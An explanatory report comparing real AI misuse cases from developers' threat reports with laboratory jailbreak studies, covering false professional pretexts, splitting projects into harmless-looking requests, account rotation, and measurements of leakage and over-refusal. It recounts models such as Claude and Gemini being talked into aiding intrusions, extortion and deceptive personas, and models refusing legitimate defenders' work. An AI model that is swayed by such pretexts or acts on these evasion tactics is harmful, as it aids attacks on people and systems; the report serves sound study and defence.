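# How people evade AI safeguards in real misuse, compared with laboratory jailbreaks

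## Which safeguards do people try to evade, and how do we know about it?

Developers of large AI models forbid some uses of them, such as breaking into computer networks, running scams or designing weapons. Safeguards are measures meant to stop those uses. The best known is refusal, in which the model declines a request because its developer trained it to. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) also screen messages with separate software, restrict who may open an account, investigate suspicious customers and ban the ones they catch.

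Some people try to get the forbidden help anyway. Public knowledge of their methods comes from two kinds of source. Developers publish misuse reports, usually case studies of harmful use they found on their own services. Researchers attack the same safeguards in laboratory tests and count how often they get through.

### The layers that one request meets

A request for a model to look for weaknesses in a company's web server typically meets five layers of safeguards, though the details differ between developers and between one developer's models. The developer has different information at each layer.

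Access rules apply before a customer sends a first prompt. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. The developer can see a new customer's internet address and email address, may ask for a phone number, and requires a card for paid use. Customers can fake all of these details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian propaganda workers who registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, services that make traffic appear to come from another country. Russian operators reached ChatGPT the same way, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Larger networks have paid with virtual or stolen cards. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country,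 and it bans accounts that fail, but a customer who raises no suspicion may never face this check.

Once a person has access to the service, their message reaches the model, which may refuse. The model receives the text of the current conversation and any standing instructions from the customer's software. Unless the service carries memory between sessions, the model has no record of what the person asked in earlier ones. Even with memory, it has no record of what they asked from another account. It also cannot verify a user's claim about who they are.

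In one of Anthropic's cases, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people, but advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary roleplay app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the money-making was visible within any single conversation. Missing information does not explain every failure to refuse, though. In a small number of sampled conversations, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness, but the model stayed in character.

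A classifier is a separate model that works alongside the main one, reading requests or answers and blocking or flagging those it scores as dangerous. Developers can strengthen it without retraining the main model. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported that Google had used its findings about misuse to strengthen both its classifiers and its main model. Like the main model, a classifier works on the text of an exchange, perhaps with some of the surrounding conversation. It also covers only the subjects its developer built it for. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, because the proposed experiments aimed to change how well the virus spreads and evades immunity. Two other research projects, on venoms and toxins, went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic said this was by design, because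 it had built the classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these researchers were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Coverage also varies by model. A researcher planning bird flu experiments did all of the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked it.

All of this takes seconds. Review comes later, when investigators or automated systems go back over stored conversations. At this stage the developer can read an account's whole history and connect accounts that share payment details, network addresses or habits. OpenAI explained in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its investigators use the company's own models to pursue leads and assess what a group is trying to do. The chikungunya request reached the classifier as a single grant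 application, but Anthropic's investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers, some with military affiliations, access to models unavailable in their countries.

Review requires records, however, and providers do not keep the requests and answers of some customers, under an arrangement called zero data retention. The chikungunya platform sent traffic through such a service, which hid the content.

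The last layer of safeguards is the account ban, which removes only the accounts that investigators have linked to an operation. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator was back within days, and within weeks was running development from consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Developers try to keep banned operators out by identifying the organisation behind a group of accounts, or by building detectors for its habits so that they recognise it when it returns.

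### Jailbreaks, red-teaming and dual-use requests

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained or set up to withhold. Criminals use jailbreaks, and so do red-teamers, who have permission to attack a system so they can find its weaknesses before others do. The two groups can use identical inputs, but they differ in whether they have permission and in what they do with the answer.

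Many requests are ambiguous in the same way because they are dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. For example, an office administrator might give a model the version number of the company's mail server and ask which known security flaws affect it, so that she can decide what to repair. An attacker could ask for the same list in the same words to decide how to break in. If the developer lets the model answer everyone, it helps the attacker, but refusing everyone would leave the administrator worse off.

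Such requests are common in security work. They come from penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, and from players of capture-the-flag, a competition to break into practice systems. Whether an answer is harmful depends on who is asking and what they mean to do with it, which refusals and classifiers have to infer from text. Anthropic makes a related point about biology, where openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, because a capable one can keep each exchange looking like ordinary research. A safeguard that looks only for bad intentions will therefore tend to catch the least sophisticated actors.

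### The misuse reports

OpenAI published the first of these reports with Microsoft on 14 February 2024. It had closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used its models to look up public information, translate, find errors in code and write simple scripts. OpenAI considered this consistent with its earlier red-teaming, in which outside security experts found that GPT-4 added little to what attackers could already do with ordinary tools.

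Google followed with a report in January 2025. Computer Weekly reported that Google's investigators had seen only a "handful" of cases in which attackers tried publicly known jailbreak prompts on Gemini, and that they considered these attempts low-effort. Anthropic published its first report in March 2025 and others in August and November. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 Google published several instalments of a regular series. The May instalment, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google, 2026), drew on the company's incident-response work for hacked organisations as well as on activity in Gemini.

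Anthropic's latest report, published on 10 September 2026, covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, election manipulation and weapons software. OpenAI's latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, followed on 8 October and describes a Russian-run research centre aimed at Latin America and a set of fake journalists run from Iran. The groups of early 2024 had used AI roughly as an office worker might, but in most of Anthropic's recent hacking cases the model carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. Google's latest report, published on 16 November and subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", likewise describes attackers moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work with little supervision.

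Cases come to light in various ways. Anthropic's chikungunya investigation began with a blocked request, and its investigation into a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic began with a tip from outside researchers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake expert institute with its own index of national "sovereignty". The developers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes the cases it selects as notable and novel rather than typical.

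### One answer or a whole operation

In a laboratory study, researchers compile a list of harmful requests, put them to a model using the attack they want to test, and have people or another model grade the answers. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests that got a harmful answer. Because they know how many attempts they made, they can compare one attack with another, or the same attack on two models. Misuse reports seldom allow such comparisons, because nobody knows how many operations went unnoticed.

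Laboratory researchers, though, usually score one answer, while a misuse report describes an operation that may last for weeks. In a case that Google published, someone asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system that had already been compromised, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer for safety reasons. The person asked again, claiming to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, and got useful information. Laboratory researchers would have recorded one failed attempt and one successful one, then moved on to the next request. Google's investigators saw that the same person, having found a story that worked, kept using it for several weeks to get help with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or access) and other work.

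Scores for single answers can therefore make a safeguard look better than it is. In Anthropic's report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator, which would be a respectable result on a test of such requests. The operator still obtained fake login pages and spyware, much of it by asking for smaller pieces that looked like ordinary web development.

They can also make the danger look greater than it is. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill some 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles. A grader would presumably have marked many of them as harmful, but Anthropic found little sign that real readers paid attention. A group in Yemen got help with guidance software for a rocket, test-fired it, and returned within hours to ask why the test had failed. In both cases the safeguards failed to block some harmful use, but the harm still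 depended on what happened outside the conversation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) noted that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. A success rate measured on a single model doesn't account for attackers who may take a refused request elsewhere.

### Three ways round

Three tactics recur in the misuse reports. The first is the pretext, a false story about who the user is or why they are asking, such as the capture-the-flag story above. It is aimed mainly at the model's refusals. The second is task splitting, which research papers call decomposition, where the user divides a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. The rocket builders in Yemen spread their work over several sessions so that no single session revealed their full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests,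 but others got through. The third is account rotation, where the user spreads activity over many accounts, or replaces banned ones, so that no single account shows all of it. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news. Resellers and thieves do this as a business, selling access through accounts and keys registered to other people.

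## Why does posing as a penetration tester or a competition player work?

A penetration tester and a criminal hacker do much of the same work. Both look for machines reachable from the internet, try known flaws and weak passwords, and see how far they can get once inside. The tester has the owner's permission, usually in a contract that the model never sees. An attacker who wants a model's help can therefore claim to have such a contract, or say the target is a practice machine built for a competition.

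### Who the attackers claimed to be

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and hold it for ransom. The operation may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. In standing instructions that accompanied every session, the criminal claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts. Claude Code then scanned for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, disguised malicious software and sorted the stolen files. It also worked out how much to demand from each victim and wrote the ransom notes, which asked for between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic mentions no initial refusal and does not explain how it found the operation. It banned the accounts and began building a classifier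 for this kind of activity.

The ransom notes are hard to reconcile with the cover story, since no support contract involves threatening to publish a client's records. The pretext may have helped get Claude started, but it should have stopped being believable by then. The case suggests that a model that has accepted a job may not reconsider it when later tasks contradict the original description.

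A month later Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and named GTG-1002 (GTG-10002 in its September 2026 report). According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. They also split the attack into small technical tasks, so the pretext was only part of how they got Claude to help.

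By Anthropic's estimate, Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, from finding flaws to sorting stolen data, while people approved the main steps. Anthropic wrote that the operators had to convince Claude to take part, but it does not describe a particular request that Claude refused. The story worked for long enough for the operators to launch the campaign. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, and over the next ten days it mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

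The capture-the-flag case shows the effect of the pretext most clearly, because Gemini refused and then helped. Google linked the actor to China. After the first success, the actor began many requests about particular programs and email services by mentioning the competition. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, concluded that the actor had apparently learned from the exchange. The actor used the story to get help with phishing, break-ins and the development of web shells, which are small programs that an intruder plants on a web server to send it commands. Google disabled the actor's accounts.

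In the same report, Google described an Iranian state group, TEMP.Zagros, also known as Muddy Water, that was starting to write its own malicious software. When Gemini returned safety responses, the group's members posed as students finishing a university project or said they were writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google does not specify which requests then succeeded. The group also asked for help with a script that contained the encryption key and the address of the server controlling its software, and Google used these details to disrupt the wider campaign.

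In February 2026 Google reported that a user from APT31, a group based in China, had claimed to be a security researcher trying out a new testing tool. The group also told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert and had it analyse weaknesses and draw up testing plans for specific targets in the United States. Google wrote that the activity in this part of its report had triggered safety responses, but it did not specify what Gemini withheld from APT31 and what it provided. Google disabled the group's accounts and said the case blurred the line between a routine security assessment and reconnaissance for an attack.

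### The breach of Mexican government agencies

All but one of these accounts come from the company whose model the attackers used. The exception is a case that Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, published in February 2026. Its researchers were looking for traces that hackers leave online when they found publicly accessible records of an attack on Mexican government agencies, including long conversations with Claude.

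Claims Journal (2026) reported that the attacker, writing in Spanish, told Claude to act as an elite hacker and asked for a penetration test of Mexico's federal tax authority. The attacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward organisations pay to people who find and report flaws in their systems. Claude warned early on that the user might have malicious intent, and balked when the attacker added instructions to delete logs and command history. "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions," it replied, explaining that a real participant has to document them.

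The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed written plan, which Gambit says got past the safeguards. SC Media instead credited prompts written as if for authorised security research, and an Anthropic representative said the attacker had kept probing until something worked. These explanations could all be true, which makes it hard to tell how much the bounty story achieved by itself. Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests during the campaign.

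The scale of the breach is disputed. Gambit counted 150 gigabytes of stolen data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claims Journal described a single unknown user and about a month of activity, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* described a small group that breached nine agencies over two and a half months. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reports, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. Gambit also had a commercial interest in publicity, since it published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

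The exchange with Claude is better supported. Gambit supplied a transcript, and Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and acknowledged that the attacker had jailbroken the model. OpenAI also banned accounts, but said its models had refused the attacker's attempts. Gambit said ChatGPT had advised on how to move through the networks and how likely the operation was to be detected.

### Why a model accepts the story

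A model cannot verify who a user is, but it can check whether the request fits the user's story, as Claude did when the supposed bug bounty hunter wanted to erase the logs.

This check works only if the attacker asks for something a real tester would not, and many intrusions contain long stretches of work without such a request. Anthropic found that GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools that a real tester would also have used, such as network scanners and password crackers, rather than on its own malware. Google noted that the capture-the-flag prompts would have been harmless coming from an actual competitor. An attacker can also learn from an objection that identifies the suspicious instruction, and leave that instruction out next time.

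Checking a user's profession would not always help, because an attacker's claim to work in security may be partly true. Anthropic's September 2026 report described a criminal linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. In a separate espionage group in China, one operator had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. Both could have described themselves as security workers with some justification, but they still needed permission from each system's owner to attack it. For a capture-the-flag player, the equivalent question is whether the machine belongs to the competition.

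Attackers also use professional fronts outside hacking. Anthropic found a China-based user drafting plans for an anti-torpedo weapon while posing as a manufacturer in the US defence sector. A platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia was presented as a defensive tool against disinformation. Each cover story described ordinary professional work that resembled the forbidden project, which gave the model an innocent explanation for requests that might otherwise look suspicious.

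Refusing all such work would defeat the pretext but also deny help to honest testers and defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures part of that harm using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender doing work the event permitted. The paper examines responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's openly available Llama 3.3.

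The models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them, and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. Campbell and colleagues also counted evasive or generic answers as refusals, so these figures overstate outright denials, though generic advice may be of little use to a defender during an attack.

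In one study, models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of other prompts. But a program that predicted refusals from these words and from claims of authorisation did little better than chance, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning did much better. The models seem to have reacted to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests, which defenders cannot avoid when they ask about attacks.

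Campbell and colleagues argue that this puts defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can switch to models without safeguards. The argument is weaker if those models are less useful. The attackers described above kept trying to persuade Claude and Gemini after refusals, which suggests they thought these two models were worth the effort. Still, a stricter refusal rule would burden every honest tester, and a determined attacker might need only a more convincing story to get past it.

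### How this differs from laboratory role-play

Researchers were studying invented roles well before these cases became public. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered an influential explanation of why such prompts work. Developers train a model to continue text and follow instructions, and also to avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak can bring them into conflict by making refusal look like a failure to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues called this competing objectives. A separate weakness, which they called mismatched generalisation, arises when the model can understand an unusual kind of input, such as encoded text, that its safety training did not cover.

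Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts for *"Do Anything Now"*, all of which had circulated on forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The title comes from a well-known family of prompts that told ChatGPT to become a character with no restrictions. The most effective prompts succeeded on about 95% of test questions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These prompts tended to be long, and people copied and adapted them, which gave developers something recognisable to train against.

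In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Zeng, Lin and colleagues used requests that were closer to ordinary conversation and needed no strange characters or fictional assistant. They trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including appeals to authority and misrepresentation of oneself. With up to ten attempts per request, they reported success rates above 92% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of Meta's Llama 2. Of these three lines of research, this one most resembles the security pretexts, although it tested individual harmful requests rather than weeks of technical work.

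A tester's false claim only partly resembles the older role-play prompts. "Do Anything Now" prompts give the model a role and ask it to ignore its rules, while someone posing as a tester claims a role for themselves and leaves the rules in place. Anthropic wants Claude to assist cybersecurity professionals, so if the claim were true, helping would often be the right decision. Because the model is applying a reasonable rule to false information, training it to refuse requests to drop its rules would not solve this problem.

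The two kinds of prompt also differ in how easy they are to block. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for a character without restrictions, so a classifier that blocks those requests will inconvenience almost nobody. But a claim to be working on a competition problem could come from any of the students who enter such competitions, and blocking it would stop many people who are telling the truth as well as the attackers.

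Real attackers combine giving the model a role with lying about themselves. The person behind the Mexican breach told Claude to act as an elite hacker and also claimed to be a bounty hunter. APT31 gave Gemini an expert persona and lied about the group's purpose. Anthropic used the term "role-play" for the GTG-1002 pretext, though the operators were the ones playing a part. A laboratory result for "role-play" may therefore describe something quite different from a misuse case with the same label.

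Some roles do not disguise the user's purpose. In two operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, users in China told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government, then used it to monitor dissidents. These instructions stated the purpose fairly openly, and in one of the linked surveillance cases Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. A role can help organise a job even when it hides nothing, so an assigned persona in a misuse report is not always a successful deception.

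### What happens when users claim authorisation

Claiming a professional role does not always make a model more likely to comply. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of defenders' prompts that mentioned being on the defending team, taking part in the competition or having authorisation, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a statement.

One possible explanation is that claiming to be a penetration tester or competition player alerts the model that a request is sensitive. Another is that the model has learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. If the second is right, attackers' false claims have made true ones less useful. Training against the pretext would then have some effect, but it would also make models less helpful to honest people who make the same claim.

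The evidence that claiming authorisation backfires is only suggestive. The published percentages imply that only about 130 of the 2,390 prompts contained such a claim. Students may also have added one more often when asking for something sensitive, in which case the request itself could explain the refusal. The most striking result, a 50% refusal rate for prompts containing both a claim and a word such as "exploit", appears to be based on about ten prompts.

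Campbell and colleagues rephrased prompts to remove the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same. However, they describe rephrasing the prompts that the models had refused. If they reran only those, the refusal rate would probably have fallen somewhat even without the rephrasing, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on another attempt.

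Even if the effect is real, it does not contradict the misuse cases. The students were asking for legitimate help, and the models answered most of their requests without being told about any authorisation. Claiming it could therefore help little and could make a request look suspicious. Google's attacker made the claim after a refusal, when it could not make the outcome worse. The same model might be less likely to answer an acceptable request that comes with an unprompted justification, but more likely to answer a refused one after an innocent explanation. The models still answered nearly four in five of the students' prompts that claimed authorisation.

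Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran a test closer to an actual intrusion. Four models, told that the test was authorised, each made 100 attempts to break into a practice system. If a model refused at the start, the software told it once more that the test was authorised. No model kept refusing after that in any of the 400 runs.

The misuse cases would lead one to expect this result, but no comparison group attacked the same system without the claim, so the models might have gone ahead anyway. The claim was also true, because Erdem owned the target and had built it for the purpose. Erdem considers the result consistent with competing objectives. It is equally consistent with models that correctly help with authorised tests and cannot tell when a user is lying about one.

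Server errors can be miscounted as refusals. Erdem's first draft gave Claude Sonnet 4 a refusal rate of 42%, but a later check of the full logs found that every apparent refusal was an error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers.

A direct test would take requests that a model refuses, retry some with a false but plausible professional claim and the rest unchanged, and compare the results. Neither Campbell and colleagues nor Erdem did this, and the models they used are older than those attackers can use now. It therefore remains uncertain how much a pretext helps attackers, though the misuse reports leave little doubt that it sometimes works.

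*SudoBench* (2026) examines what AI agents do when evidence of permission comes from somewhere other than the user's own claims. The software running the agent supplies information about whether the user is authenticated and what they are allowed to do. Another model classified the agents' reasons in a random sample of 500 correct refusals from tests of ten models. In 71.8% of them, the agent referred to the authorisation information, for example by pointing out that the user lacked a required permission. Another 10.0% had an unrelated reason, and 18.2% were unclear.

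The sample contained only correct refusals, so it doesn't show how often the agents wrongly went ahead. The judging model also saw at most the first 250 characters of each refusal. Still, the result suggests that models can use a record of permission when they have one. Gemini, by contrast, had only the capture-the-flag player's word that the competition existed.

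## How does splitting a project into harmless-looking requests get past checks?

An attacker can split a harmful project into small requests that honest people also make, then combine the results somewhere else. No single request looks suspicious, so the attacker may not need to give the model a pretext for it.

Models and most classifiers assess one request at a time, sometimes along with the surrounding conversation. Each assessment can be correct, and the user can still get help with a project that these checks would have blocked if the whole project had been visible. A jailbreak tries to extract an answer that the model should withhold, whereas splitting may use only answers that the developer is content for the model to give.

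*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares this problem to an older one in data privacy. Organisations used to remove names from records about people and assume that this made the records anonymous. But a few ordinary facts can identify someone in combination even when no single fact does, so anyone who already knew those facts about a person could pick out their record.

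A more accurate check on single requests would not solve the problem either. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same requests could come from one attacker who pools the answers or from unrelated people who each wanted one of them.

### Split work in the misuse reports

In a case that Anthropic published in September 2026, an Iranian operator built fake login pages and spyware to target people inside Iran. The operator, whom Anthropic calls GTG-30006 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people it catches misusing AI), worked through free accounts in 16 organisations with one user each. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the operator spread pieces of web development over later, smaller sessions.

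Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller sessions, so the size of the drop is unknown. The requests may also have differed in more than size, because by the later sessions the operator had seen what Claude refused and could have dropped the requests likely to be refused or worded the others more carefully.

Splitting may not explain all the help the operator got. Anthropic links splitting to the phishing pages and the tools for delivering malware, but describes the spyware separately. The spyware recorded victims' keystrokes and took screenshots, functions that are hard to mistake for parts of an ordinary website. The model may simply have failed to refuse some of the requests.

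The rocket builders in Yemen, GTG-87001, were running three weapons programmes, including one for a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. They used Claude Code in place of human software engineers, divided the work between sessions, and hid their goals and the products the software was for. Flight software has many civilian uses, so a session about one component could look legitimate as long as nobody mentioned a weapon. Anthropic found that people in its other weapons-development cases also spread work over many sessions to conceal what they were building.

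GTG-27006, apparently a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to find goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Because companies routinely ask suppliers for prices, each request seemed mundane, which Anthropic said made such activity particularly hard to identify.

The same person also used Claude to write briefings for their director that openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. In this case, the provider already had evidence of intent, and the price requests looked harmless only when checked without it.

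The dating-app studio, GTG-15001, did not need to split anything into smaller requests. Each conversation was complete. Claude's 4,700-plus personas produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but however many of these a reviewer read, only a comparison with the studio's advertising would have exposed the fraud.

However, Anthropic found that the studio's instructions told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. These were clues, but an honest roleplay app might also want its characters to stay in character. The studio gave the video calls to paid workers and mixed their profiles in with the artificial ones, about one for every three. It also used other companies' models for other jobs, so Claude handled only one part of the business.

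OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study from its October 2025 report, describes accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. ChatGPT refused their direct requests for malicious content, including exploits and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types). The operator behind the accounts then mostly asked for pieces of code that are not harmful in themselves, and probably assembled them into malicious software. OpenAI inferred this last step because it could not see what happened outside its service. It did see the operator return repeatedly to the same code in different conversations, which it associated with continuing development.

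OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the group abilities it could not have got from public sources. That limits how much the group gained by splitting up the project, but it doesn't account for the time that a criminal who already knows how to write a program can save by having a model write and correct parts of it.

These cases cannot show how common splitting is, because an operation that split its work well enough to avoid suspicion would be less likely to appear in misuse reports.

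### Hiding a project, or just dividing the work

People build almost all software in pieces. A programmer works on one component at a time, opens a new session when the old one gets unwieldy, and leaves other components to colleagues. The records of a split project can therefore look much the same whether or not anyone split it to hide what they were building.

The weapons builders in Yemen did some of both. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing what the first had written. Anthropic compares this to a lead delegating work on a small engineering team, and many legitimate users of coding agents do the same. The group also hid what the software was for, which is better evidence of concealment than the way it divided the work.

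Agents can also divide the work themselves. GTG-10007, a Chinese espionage group, ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent split the work among many subagents running in parallel. Each subagent received a fraction of the operation, but the obvious reason is speed. The group also saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each new session could resume with the accumulated context, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to keep the model from seeing the whole operation.

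In other cases, it is harder to tell whether people split up the work to avoid detection. Nimmo and colleagues describe a group of Korean-language accounts that were trying to develop malicious software. Each account seemed to be used for only one purpose, which would stop any single account from revealing the whole operation, but would also be expected if each belonged to a different programmer with a different job. Many of the accounts were active in the same narrow periods, which fits a team working regular hours but doesn't rule out that the team divided the work to hide it.

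*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from outside cybercrime. In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT several factual questions. According to press reports the paper cites, he did not ask directly how to build the bomb. Brown and colleagues treat this as a harmful task divided into innocent-looking queries. He may have been avoiding a refusal, or he may have asked only about what he did not know.

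Changing approach after a refusal is better evidence of concealment, as is lying about the purpose of the work. The malware developers OpenAI described changed their approach, and the Yemen group lied about its purpose. But AI companies seldom publish the conversations, so outsiders usually have to trust the companies' reading of a user's motives.

Whether a user split a project to evade checks or just to organise the work matters when a provider decides whom to ban. A safeguard that treated divided work as suspicious would flag a great deal of ordinary programming. Nimmo and colleagues place a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, and write that OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges. A check on single requests, however, misses the project just as easily whatever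 the user's reason for splitting it.

### Measuring what leaks across answers

Attack success rate is a poor measure of splitting because it counts harmful answers, and a split attack may succeed without producing any. Glukhov and colleagues proposed measuring what the attacker has learned by the end. They distinguish a "security adversary", such as a jailbreaker, who makes the model produce a forbidden answer, from an "inferential adversary", who works out forbidden knowledge from permitted answers.

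Their experiment used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry from WMDP, a public test set. A small model played the attacker. The researchers first recorded the probability, *p*, that it gave to the correct option. The small model then put questions of its own to a larger, guarded model, collected what was useful in the replies and returned to the original question. If it now gave the correct option a probability of *q*, the leakage was:

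*q* × log(*q* / *p*)

The logarithm measures how far the replies raised the attacker's confidence in the correct answer. Multiplying by *q* gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. If the probability rises from 10% to 90% on one question and from 0.1% to 0.9% on another, both rise ninefold, but the first scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02 (using natural logarithms). The second score should be low because an attacker who is 0.9% sure of the right answer still has almost nothing to act on.

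A classifier checked the guarded model's inputs and outputs, and the researchers kept only questions that it flagged as unsafe. They compared splitting with PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to try to get another to comply. On biology questions, leakage was 0.95 with splitting and 0.43 with PAIR when a Mistral model was the attacker, and 0.59 and 0.28 when a Llama model was. Splitting also leaked more on chemistry questions, although with the Mistral attacker the difference could easily have been chance.

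Splitting also set off the classifier less often. With the Mistral attacker, it triggered about 0.3 flags per attack in both subjects, while PAIR triggered 1.15 in biology and 2.07 in chemistry. A typical attack had six exchanges. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR did worse because it had to get a forbidden question past the filter and get a clear answer at the same time, while the splitting attack could extract a little information from every reply.

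They also proved that limiting leakage makes a system less useful to honest users. Suppose a provider caps the amount of dangerous knowledge that any one exchange can leak. Someone who asks ten questions may collect ten times that amount, or more if the answers reinforce one another, so the cap has to be very low to stop a patient attacker. One way to enforce it is to withhold answers at random, but a system that answers only one question in five is only a fifth as useful to an honest person asking the same things. This calculation assumes that the system judges each exchange without any memory of the others, whereas monitors built against splitting try to take earlier exchanges into account.

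### Tests on questions that models refuse

Brown and colleagues objected to the choice of test questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions when asked directly, so an attacker would have had no reason to split them. Splitting lowered accuracy when a model was willing to answer. The objection does not refute the earlier result, because Glukhov and colleagues selected questions that their classifier would have flagged. But it does mean that their experiment provides little evidence about whether splitting gets around a model's own refusals.

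Brown and colleagues therefore made a harder test. They had GPT-4.1 write new biology questions and kept a question only if safety-trained models refused it, small unguarded models usually got it wrong, and several capable models with weaker safeguards agreed on the answer. About 1% of the questions met these conditions, which left 50. A small unguarded model then split each question into parts, sent the parts to a guarded model, and used the replies to choose an answer. The researchers gave several jailbreak methods the same limit of twelve calls to the guarded model per question.

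The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The third column gives the score for the jailbreak that did best on each model, and the last column gives the score for the newer of the two splitting attacks that Brown and colleagues tested.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
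| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting had a large advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which resisted them, and a smaller advantage on o3. On the other five models, the two approaches were within seven percentage points of each other. This is consistent with splitting being most useful against models that have become good at recognising openly harmful requests, but two models are not much evidence for that, and all the results are based on the same 50 questions.

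Guessing among four options would get about a quarter of the questions right, so a score of 50.6% is roughly twice what guessing would achieve. The very low scores for direct questions reflect refusals, which counted as wrong answers. Even when the requests were split, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than half of them, answering only 48.3% and 42.0% respectively.

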